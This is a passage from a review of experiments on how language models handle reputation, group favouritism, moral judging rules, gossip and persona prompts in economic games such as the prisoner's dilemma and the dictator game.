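
Records helped in three of the games, but much less than keeping the same partner did, and they didn't help at all in the traveller's dilemma. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. If later partners responded by defecting for as long as the record showed the defection, the defector would lose 1 point in each of up to three later rounds, or 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 2 points on average. A selfish player whose partners respond to records should therefore cooperate, so the incentives don't explain why records helped so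 little.

Part of the problem was that the models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The reputation gap compares how a player treats good and bad records, so a player who behaves this way can have a large gap and still give others little reason to earn a good record.

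The comparison with partners who had no history needs care, though, because such partners appear only in the first round, before the model has met any defectors. Cooperation may have fallen afterwards because of what happened to the model in earlier rounds, and not because it responded badly to a partner's record of cooperation. Introducing newcomers halfway through the game could separate the two explanations.

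Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the longer record did more harm than good. Results were lower with the longer record in all four games, but they also ran the prisoner's dilemma with four other combinations of record length and chance of continuing, and in two of those the longer record did better. There is no close human comparison. The paper cites a 2001 experiment in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity, but it tested whether receiving help makes people help someone else, which does not involve records.

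### Group labels and individual records

A stranger may have no record of their own but belong to a group that has one. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (October 2026) studied how models combine a partner's own record with that of the partner's group. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and ran a smaller set of tests on three Claude models. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate decisions in which Chen varied one thing at a time. Chen measured favouritism as the points a copy gave the recipient from its own group minus the points it gave the other recipient.

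According to Chen, every earlier study that sorted language models into arbitrary groups used decisions that required no sacrifice from the model. Chen therefore ran one version in which the model had to give all ten points away and another in which it could keep some, so that giving meant a sacrifice. In the table, the label effect is the favouritism that group names produce without any history, and the history effect is what ten rounds of play add when the names are visible.

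| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
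| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra could not keep any points, it gave nearly all of them to its own group, based only on the group's name. When it could keep points, the effect of the group label fell by three-quarters. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Chen concludes that models act out their group membership when they have a free choice between two groups, and that most of this stops when they could keep the points instead. The share of all-or-nothing splits fell by more than half even when Chen deleted only the sentence telling the model it would receive nothing either way.

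In the costly version, the history effect reflects greater generosity as well as greater partiality. The models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average without a history, but nearly all of them kept less than 3 with one. A model that keeps six points has only four to give, so its favouritism can't exceed four. Suppose a model always gives its own group three-quarters of whatever it gives away. If it keeps six points, it gives 3 and 1, and its favouritism is 2. If it keeps nothing, it gives 7.5 and 2.5, and its favouritism is 5, though its preference between the groups is the same. Generosity alone can't explain the effect in models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave every point to its own group after a history.

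The effect also depends on the prompt's wording for the weaker models. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.8 to −0.1. Chen makes the strong claim for only nine of the fifteen models.

To find out what the models learn from their history, Chen replaced the ten rounds of real play with scripts. In the partisan script, each group favours its own members. In the even script, everyone splits equally. In the reversed script, the model's own group favours the other one. The conflict script is partisan overall, but the candidate from the model's own group has given the model only 0 to 2 points out of 10 each time, while the candidate from the other group has given it 8 to 10.

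| Model | Partisan | Even | Reversed | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after the reversed script, so they do not always favour their own. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

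In the conflict script, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. For models in between, the result depended on what the prompt displayed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o favoured the outsider when Chen hid the group names at the moment of choice, but slightly favoured their own group when the names were visible.

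Strictly, this is direct reciprocity, because the outsider had been generous to the model itself, although Chen calls it a victory for individual reputation. A later experiment is a better example of sensitivity to reputation. When models were told that a member of their own group had been caught cheating, fourteen of the fifteen gave the cheater almost nothing. In a further test with eight models, seven gave a tournament winner who had cheated about 5 to 6 points fewer than one who had won honestly. The cheating hardly affected how the models treated the rest of the group, so they attached the bad record to the individual rather than to the group label.

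### GPT-6 Astra in even and partisan company

In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. After the partisan script, however, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

Chen's explanation is that Astra copies what it has seen others do. In live play, all eight players were copies of Astra, and all of them opened with an equal split. Each saw the other seven divide equally and kept doing the same, so there was no favouritism to copy. Scripted histories let Chen show Astra favouritism that had not arisen in live play. Showing it only its own scripted favouritism had almost no effect (0.2 points), while showing it only what others had done produced an effect of 5.0 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also split equally in live play and followed the scripted histories.

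Rewarding individuals for their generosity would explain much of this just as well. A player's log contains only the divisions it took part in, so Astra mostly saw how others had treated it. In the partisan script, members of its own group had given it the most, so a player that rewards generosity to itself would favour its own group afterwards. In the conflict script, the same player would favour the generous outsider, where copying the group would predict the opposite. Such a player would also ignore a log of its own past gifts, as Astra did.

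Reciprocity can't explain everything, however. In another experiment, Chen wrote a continuation in which Astra joined a different group. Astra kept rewarding familiar members of the old group who had been good to it, but among strangers it favoured those with the new group's label, even though no stranger had ever given it anything. Astra seems to repay the individuals it knows and use the group's behaviour as a guide to everyone else.

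Eight copies of Astra playing one another would appear impartial. Anyone testing models before putting them to work together could not use that result to predict what Astra does after joining players who already favour their own side.

### Human patterns that did and did not reappear

Chen also compared the models with findings from social psychology, but did not test people on the same tasks. The models reproduced several of these findings. When two members of a model's own group repeatedly mistreated it while the others went along, all fifteen OpenAI models went from identifying with their group to rejecting it. For fourteen of them, a public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or repayment did. Shame over a member's cheating lasted longer than pride in a member's success, and the models gave their group higher ratings once it had condemned the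 cheater. On GPT-4.1 mini, members of a minority favoured their own group more strongly than members of the majority did.

Three other human patterns were missing from the models. People often judge a wrongdoer from their own group more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing (the black sheep effect), but several of the models were more lenient towards their own. People in a poor group also tend to move to a richer one when they can, but the models almost never did. Eight of the fifteen turned down every free offer to move, and another six accepted at most 10% of them. When a member of the group shared a prize with everyone, the models treated that member better but were no more generous to the rest of the group.

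Many of the patterns that reappeared were in questionnaire answers, while the missing ones mostly concern what the models did with points or membership. A model can learn from its training text how a betrayed or ashamed person would answer a questionnaire, but it is less clear that it would learn how many points such a person would hand over.

### Do models care about their own reputation?

The models' responses to other players' records are well established. They appear in SODE's private trials, in CoopEval, where models defect heavily against known defectors, and in how models treat Chen's cheater. Evidence that models play differently when others can see their own record is harder to find, because most experiments that make a player's choices visible also show that player what the others have done.

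Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a public goods game with ten players and ten rounds. Contributions declined when players saw only the group's average, and publishing each player's contribution roughly cancelled the decline. Hu and colleagues attribute this to social pressure, but players could also have been responding to one another's contributions. When the models then played a single round with nine strangers, most went back to acting in their own interest.

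The best evidence for image concern comes from the donor game. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told eight models to pursue their own interest and had recipients post public comments about how donors had treated them. In a game with no fixed end, adding these comments raised giving from 0% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and from 0% to 98% for o4-mini. When the models knew which round would be the last, those that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with public comments. Donors could read about recipients in both versions, so knowing a partner's record was not enough to make them generous. They gave when a good reputation could still benefit them. The comparison doesn't fully separate concern for one's own image from responses to a partner's record, because a game in which nobody gives also produces no good records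 to reward.

This is strategic concern for reputation, which the instructions invited, rather than the kind that keeps people generous merely because someone is watching. It may also be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose when later rounds counted for more, as it should if players are building a reputation. But in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, when models saw only the partner's own record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable.

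The behavior of Chen's models looks more like embarrassment. After a member of their group was caught cheating, nearly all the OpenAI models gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. GPT-4.1 did so less often once the rest of the group had condemned the cheater, as if the cheating no longer reflected on it. But the models had no way to disavow the cheater privately, so giving up the point could equally have expressed disapproval.

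A cleaner test would change only whether others can see the choice. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) does this for group votes, using two prompts that differ in one sentence, which specifies whether the ballot is named or secret. Neither prompt mentions a score or indicates which vote the others would approve of. The same sentence could be used in a one-round dictator game, where there are no later partners to impress, to show whether a model gives more just because someone will know.

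## Judging others and sustaining cooperation in groups

In the experiments on reputation, researchers gave each model a partner's score or a list of the partner's past moves. Outside the laboratory, people must first decide whether a refusal to help reflects badly on the person who refused. Groups that decide this differently can end up with very different amounts of cooperation, even if they share the same rule for how to treat good and bad partners.

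### Rules for judging a refusal

In theories of indirect reciprocity, an observer sees a donor help or refuse a recipient and then labels the donor good or bad. Under a first-order rule, such as image scoring (reduced here to good or bad), the label depends only on what the donor did. Under a second-order rule, such as simple standing, stern judging or shunning, it also depends on whether the recipient was already labeled good. The table gives the label a donor receives under each rule.

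| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Suppose Ann has a bad reputation because she has refused to help everyone, and Ben, who has always helped, refuses to help her. Under image scoring, Ben now has a bad reputation too. Carla, who helps only people with good reputations, therefore refuses Ben and gets a bad reputation herself, so one refusal that most people would understand can start a chain of them. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ben keeps his good reputation and Carla helps him. If Ben helps Ann instead, he keeps his good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging.

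Image scoring can still keep out players who never help. Such a player saves the cost c of each gift but misses the benefit b whenever the next donor knows its record. Never helping is therefore a losing strategy if qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the record. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that the weakness of image scoring lies with players who help everybody. They earn as much as image scorers while everyone is helping, so they can become common. Players who never help can then profit from their help.

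### The rules that 21 models applied

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, worked out which rules language models use to judge people. They wrote 43,200 short prompts about one person helping or refusing another, varying the cultures the names came from and what was requested, such as money or food. Each prompt told the model what it supposedly already thought of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The prompts were split equally among the four rows of the table above, and the share of "good" answers for each row gives a model's rule as four probabilities. A model that followed simple standing perfectly would have the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 1.

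Twenty of the 21 models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest models. The models disagreed about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged a refusal, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, so they made more use of information about the recipient.

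Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people who all adopt one model's verdicts. Each simulated person always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing, and occasionally copies someone else's strategy. The chance of copying is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other person's strategy earns on average. The chance is 50% when the two strategies earn the same and 73% when the other person's earns one unit more. The simulation includes a 1% rate of mistakes in both helping and judging.

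When help was worth five times what the helper gave up and everyone shared the same opinions, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Stern judging probably does best because people who help everyone lose their good reputation, which keeps them from becoming common and supporting those who never help.

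Stern judging does badly when people form their opinions privately. Suppose Dan thinks a recipient is good, Eve thinks the same recipient is bad, and both see a donor help. Under stern judging, Dan approves of the donor and Eve disapproves, so they now disagree about the donor as well as the recipient. Under image scoring, both approve, because the recipient's standing doesn't matter. In the simulation, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced more cooperation than any other model's when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases.

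Small departures from a rule can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's judgments were close to the simple standing rule, but it sometimes approved of people who had refused to help a good recipient, and its version of the rule sustained little cooperation. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, but the circumstances of the request mattered more than either.

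Pires and colleagues also tried to steer four models by telling them that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, which is a sensible choice when opinions are private. When reputations are public, the same move would help a model that started near shunning but harm one that started near simple standing, so the models did not match their rule to the situation.

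This work uses simulated people and makes the strong assumption that everyone would defer to a chatbot about who is good. The rules were also measured from models' judgments of short stories, so a model that approves of refusing a bad recipient would not necessarily refuse one itself.

### One free rider in a group of three

Judging is harder in groups because a player cannot withhold help from one member without hurting the rest. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied this with a three-player public goods game. Each player can contribute 1, and the game multiplies the total by R and splits it equally among all three. With R = 2, three contributors gain 1 each. If one of them stops contributing, that player gains 4/3 and the other two gain 1/3 each. If the other two stop as well, the free rider gains nothing.

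A judging rule for this game assigns a label to each of 12 situations, and a strategy assigns an act to each of 6, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. Wei and colleagues searched them all by computer for cooperative strategies that no other strategy could displace. At R = 1.1, where contributing barely benefits the group, 128 combinations qualified. Wei and colleagues sum up their shared principle as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both others are in good standing, and a player in good standing should hold back when exactly one of the others is not.

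The principle covers groups with one free rider but leaves open how to treat two, because free riders start out rare. If the others withhold cooperation as soon as they meet one, free riding earns little and doesn't spread, so groups with two free riders hardly ever form.

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times per situation to approve or disapprove of an act, labeling the acts X and Y to avoid loaded words. Given only the game and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back almost regardless of who else was in the group, which is close to image scoring. Two longer prompts, one describing successful rules for pairs and the other explaining that holding back can be a legitimate sanction, made the models more willing to approve of punishment. But the change was largest when both of the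 other players were bad, a case that hardly matters for stability. When only one was bad, the models approved of holding back in only a minority of answers.

Wei and colleagues conclude that these models are too forgiving and would be unreliable at preventing exploitation, which is correct by the standard of their theory. But in a group with one bad player, holding back also takes money from an innocent player, and a judge who disapproves may be protecting that player. This can't fully explain the disapproval, because under the short prompt the models also disapproved of holding back from two bad players.

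The result also fits poorly with the trend towards simple standing that Pires and colleagues found, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than the models they tested. The difference may come from the prompts. Pires and colleagues described named people in need, while Wei and colleagues described an abstract burden that enables "a shared group outcome", a wording that makes contributing sound admirable whoever benefits.

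### How people judge refusals

Neither study collected people's judgments, so the closest human evidence comes from donor games. In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tested image scoring against simple standing in groups that included a player who never gave. People did not seem to excuse donors for refusing that player, which fits image scoring better. This may be because keeping track of who refused whom takes a lot of memory.

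In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), people acting as donors could pay to learn whether a recipient's earlier choices had been justified. When the price was low, they often bought this information and took it into account.

GPT-5's near-image scoring, which looks too forgiving in theory, may be fairly close to how people judge when they have little information or attention. The comparison is indirect, because the human experiments measured who received help, while the model experiments measured which label the model gave. The 43,200 prompts are short enough for people to answer a sample of them, and their answers would give both kinds of model study the human benchmark they lack.

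### Strategies passed between generations

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether models would develop reputation rules on their own. Twelve copies of one model, each starting with 10 units, played a donor game for twelve rounds. A donor could give away any amount, and the recipient got double. Players switched between donating and receiving, never met the same partner twice, and didn't know how many rounds there would be. Each donor saw information about the recipient's past behaviour. The instructions set the goal of finishing with as many units as possible but did not recommend how to use this information.

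Before playing, each copy wrote itself a strategy. After twelve rounds, the six richest copies survived, and six new copies read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations. They compare the process to companies and users replacing AI agents that perform badly.

Giving rose over the generations in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in groups of GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Flash finishing between them. Claude's strategies became more elaborate and eventually took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, the information that second-order rules require. GPT-4o's strategies became more suspicious and risk-averse. When Vallinder and Hughes added the option of spending resources to punish others, Claude's groups did even better, while the other two models' groups did not benefit. All three models date from 2024 and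 have long been superseded.

The rise in Claude's groups is notable because survival depended on being richer than the rest of the group. A player who gives less than everyone else ends up richer, unless the others notice and stop giving to it. Selection therefore works against generosity until strategies include a way to withhold help from players who give little.

Selection may not have caused the changes, though. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that each new strategy is a rewriting of older ones, and a model may tend to rewrite in one direction regardless of which strategies survive. Claude might make each strategy it rewrites a little kinder, and GPT-4o might make it a little warier. Picking the survivors at random would separate the two explanations, which is why the market study added a comparison without selection. Such gaps in design are common. Chen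 cites a review in which 90% of studies of simulated societies broke at least one principle of valid design.

Results also differed between runs of the same model. Vallinder and Hughes attribute this to the strategies that happened to come up in the first generation, so a single run is weak evidence of how a model's groups usually develop.

*Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* (Horibe and Toyokawa, 2025) measured the variety of strategies by how similar their texts were. Claude's strategies converged on cooperation and became more alike with each generation, while Gemini's stayed diverse. Strategies in human groups are probably diverse too. Even the small groups that Russell and colleagues studied included both people who responded to a recipient's record and people who ignored it. A group that has converged on one cooperative strategy may be productive,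 but it is a poor model of a human group, because people have to keep cooperating even when they disagree about how to behave.

### Gossip

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor accurate information about the recipient's past. In Zhu and colleagues' study of public comments, only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did, and everyone else had to rely on the recipient's comment. The recipient could choose among five tones for the comment, from praise to harsh criticism.

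Their analysis shows when a purely selfish donor should care about such comments. Players alternate between donating and receiving. Let γ (gamma) be how much a unit in the next round is worth compared with a unit now. Suppose everyone refuses those whom a recipient has ever reported for refusing, and recipients report truthfully. A donor who helps pays c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth γb today, and the same exchange repeats every two rounds. A donor who refuses pays nothing and never receives anything again. Helping is therefore worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or

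γ ≥ c / b.

If help is worth five times what the helper gives up, helping can be stable as long as players value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. But universal refusal is also stable, because a good reputation is worthless if nobody helps anyone. Since the theory allows both outcomes, researchers need an experiment to find out which one a group of models reaches.

With written comments, the models usually reached cooperation. They gradually shut out players who persistently refused to cooperate, and they coped with some false comments by checking them against their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the comments. People also act on gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which players relied on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable. That experiment and the one with models are too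 different to show whether models trust gossip more or less than people do.

Zhu and colleagues measured their models against the theory, which affects what counts as a fault. Without comments, a selfish player should never give, but GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 in chat mode and Llama 4 Maverick never gave. They call such giving irrational over-cooperation, but it would not be strange in people, many of whom cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Measured against people, the two models that never gave might have seemed the unusual ones.

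### Cooperation by design

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested their system RepuNet, which first appeared in 2025. It prompts models to form opinions of one another, spread gossip, and drop partners who exploit them. In three settings, including the prisoner's dilemma and a task about contributing to a shared resource, RepuNet kept cooperation from collapsing. Cooperators formed clusters, and exploiters ended up isolated.

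The models in RepuNet also tended to share praise rather than criticism. This is a little surprising, because Vallinder and Hughes cite earlier work in which language models, like people, favoured negative information when passing on stories. The tendency towards praise could come from training to be polite or from how the models were prompted to gossip.

These experiments differ in how much of the cooperation the researchers arranged.

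| Study | What the researchers supplied | What they left to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Accurate information about recipients, survival of the richest, strategies to learn from | Whether to use the information, and how |
| Zhu and colleagues | A public channel for comments, a choice of tones, prompts to reflect on long-term interests | What to write, whom to believe and when to give |
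| Ren and colleagues | Prompts for rating others, gossiping and changing partners | The content of the ratings, and whom to keep as a partner |

None of the three has a human benchmark. Zhu and colleagues add that RepuNet included altruistic agents from the start. If so, its success doesn't show that selfish agents would have built the same society.

Claude's groups in the donor game come closest to developing a reputation rule unprompted, though even they were given accurate information and a goal by the experimenters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a related objection, that such experiments show that models can sustain norms but not what the models themselves have at stake. The models may also have read about these games in training. The same paper notes that populations of models can settle on shared names for things without central coordination. Unlike helping, though,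 agreeing on a name doesn't require anyone to give something up.

Without mechanisms that support cooperation, recent models mostly stop cooperating, as they did in CoopEval's single-round games. Besides repeated play and reputation, Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on the outcome, and mediators, to whom players can delegate their decisions. Both produced more cooperation among capable models than reputation did. A contract changes the payoffs directly, so it can work without players judging each other's character.

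## What persona prompts do to the results

Copies of one model would give nearly the same answer to the same question, so researchers usually use persona prompts to make them vary. They might tell one copy that it is a 58-year-old carpenter and another that it is a 24-year-old accountant, hoping that the two will play differently and that many such players will vary roughly as people do. Other researchers use personas to represent particular people. They describe a real participant to the model, have it play as that person, and check whether it makes the choice the participant made.

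Personas change how models play. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (later renamed Gemini) played trust games between November 2023 and January 2024, each as a selfish person, as an unselfish person and without a persona. Switching the persona changed the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching the chatbot did. With an effect that large, it matters why a persona works, because a model can make human-looking choices for reasons that have little to do with how people choose.

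### Personas that name the trait

If a researcher tells a model to be selfish and it keeps the money, the experiment has mainly shown that the model follows instructions. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, came close to this design. They gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fifteen role prompts in five groups. One competitive role was a "ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", and one altruistic role was a "selfless philanthropist". Two of the three control prompts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and "You are a helpful assistant", and the third was blank. Phelps and Russell combined each role with 30 random mixtures of surface features, such as capital letters and the order of the options, and counted each of the 450 combinations as one participant.

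The players made one decision in a dictator game and played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against four scripted partners. One partner always cooperated and another always defected. The other two opened with a fixed move and then copied the player's previous move. One of these opened with cooperation (a strategy called tit for tat) and the other with defection.

| Role group | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
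|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

This order is predictable from the prompts, so we can't tell from the averages whether GPT-3.5 has a fairness concern of its own. The control group is also an imperfect baseline, because the instructions in both games required every player to act consistently with its role, even players whose role was blank. The dictator instructions added that the object was to earn money for yourself.

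Phelps and Russell wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 could turn a verbal description into suitable play, not how generous the model itself was. The informative results for that purpose concern behaviour the prompts didn't specify. No role prompt said how to treat a partner who defects. Phelps and Russell expected the cooperative players to behave roughly like tit for tat, but these players cooperated about as much with a partner who always defected as with one who merely opened with a defection. They expected the selfish players to cooperate as little as possible with everybody, but on the two older versions of the model those players cooperated more with cooperators than with defectors.

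In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) labelled players greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds, with a new offer after each refusal. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games. For each offer, the model picked a strategy from a menu that ranged from proposing very greedily to proposing very generously. According to a corrected analysis from October 2026, greedy players opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair players with a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless players with a generous one in 740 of 899. The menu practically repeats the labels, so choosing a strategy was close to matching words.

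Yadav and colleagues also scored the players against "human norms", which they set themselves with the general literature as a guide, because nobody had measured how greedy or selfless people bargain. Under these norms, a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for at most 30%. Greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% on average, and Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperativeness held them back. But people who propose in ordinary one-shot ultimatum games keep about 60%, which suggests that the "greedy" models were about as greedy as the average person. The comparison is rough because the models could haggle.

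A trait label can be part of a proper test if researchers measure the same trait in people, as Ou and colleagues did. Their human data came from 82 women who had also played a dictator game with 50 units. They classed women who gave fewer than 5 units as selfish and those who gave 15 or more as unselfish, and each group made up about 30% of the women. In the one-shot trust game, the selfish women returned 18% of the points they could have returned and the unselfish women returned 20%. The chatbots returned between 0% and 17% with a selfish persona and between 37% and 50% with an unselfish one. The gap between selfish and unselfish players was therefore 2 percentage points for the women and at least 20 for the chatbots.

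Part of this exaggeration may come from the label. A woman who gave 4 units out of 50 had not been told to be selfish, and she may not think of herself that way. But Liu and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration in their punishment game, where numerical trait scores affected the models more than the people who had supplied them.

### When one attribute brings others with it

A persona that avoids words like "selfish" may still imply those traits. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, trace this problem to a difference between human and simulated participants. People already have incomes, habits and past purchases before an experiment begins, so if the experimenter randomly assigns them to see a high or a low price, the two groups will be similar on average in these respects. A simulated participant has only the characteristics that the prompt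 suggests, so changing one of them can change the others.

Gui and Toubia asked a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the usual price. In separate prompts, they had it guess what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost, neither of which today's price should affect. The model gave higher guesses for both when the current price was higher. A shopper who paid nearly as much last time has little reason to be put off by a high price. Among 991 Americans who answered the same kind of question, demand fell as the price rose. The model's demand first rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

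The argument can be put in symbols. Let t be the attribute the researcher changes, u everything the prompt leaves open, and Y(t, u) the resulting choice. An experiment should compare different values of t using

Σ P(u) · Y(t, u),

where the sum runs over all possible u and the probabilities P(u) stay the same whatever t is. A simulation instead produces

Σ P(u | t) · Y(t, u),

in which the probabilities of the unstated characteristics depend on t.

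Suppose a researcher compares a "retired nurse" with a "young trader" to find out whether older people give more in the dictator game. Suppose also that the model can play only two kinds of character, a caring one who gives half and a competitive one who gives 10%, and that age and occupation affect only which character it plays. These figures are invented to illustrate what could happen.

| Persona | Chance of the caring character | Average gift |
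|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | 90% | 46% |
| Young nurse | 85% | 44% |
| Retired trader | 40% | 26% |
| Young trader | 20% | 18% |

The retired nurse gives 28 percentage points more than the young trader, and nearly all of that difference comes from the stereotypes attached to the two jobs. Testing all four combinations of age and job lets the researcher compare nurses with nurses and traders with traders, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of age. The word "retired" suggests a gentler character, which makes age appear to add 2 points among nurses and 8 among traders.

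The obvious next step is to put more details in the prompt. Gui and Toubia wrote 500 personas for each product, with demographic and other details, and the demand curves became more accurate but were still wrong. Added details can also distort the results. Few shoppers think about the price of a rival brand, but a model will probably use that price if the prompt includes it. Stating that the nurse and the trader both earn $60,000 would settle their incomes, but it might also lead the model to treat a game about sharing as one about who needs the money.

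Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works, for instance that the researcher is varying the price while everything else stays the same. Experimenters usually hide this from human participants, who might otherwise try to please them. In the simulations, revealing it improved the results on every model tested, with and without reasoning.

The remedy suits prices better than personas. Shops do change prices overnight, but people aren't assigned jobs at random, so a model may have trouble separating a job from the kind of person who chooses it. Researchers don't always want that separation. A researcher who wants to forecast how nurses and traders will behave needs the model to infer what usually goes with each job, and Gui and Toubia accept that such associations can be realistic and useful. But the same associations can mislead a researcher who wants to isolate the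 effect of age.

### Outsiders' portraits

Even for forecasting, the associations have to be accurate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that they are. People writing online rarely state their identity. A sighted person may well have written a passage that mentions a blind person, so a model that has to speak as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so the model tends to underrepresent less common views within a group.

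Wang and colleagues compared 3,200 people in the United States with four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in mid-2023. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked whether a model given a group's persona produced answers more like the members' or more like the imitators'. They used six measures of similarity for each model, for 24 comparisons per question.

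When asked what it is like to have the identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitators' than to group members' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers for each group also varied less than its members' answers did. Wang and colleagues consider this harmful as well as inaccurate, because outsiders have often spoken for marginalised groups and portrayed them as all alike.

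None of their questions was an economic game. In more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, personas made little difference and the models did not sound like outsiders. Choosing how many dollars to give is also a constrained task, so their other results may not apply to games.

Flattening does appear in games, however. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had ten models play the dictator game 10,000 times each, with a new random persona every time. Each persona combined nine characteristics taken from American population surveys, such as age, education and income, with one of 16 personality types. Most models' gifts still clustered at nothing and at half. In Engel's pooled human data, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything and about two-fifths gave some other amount.

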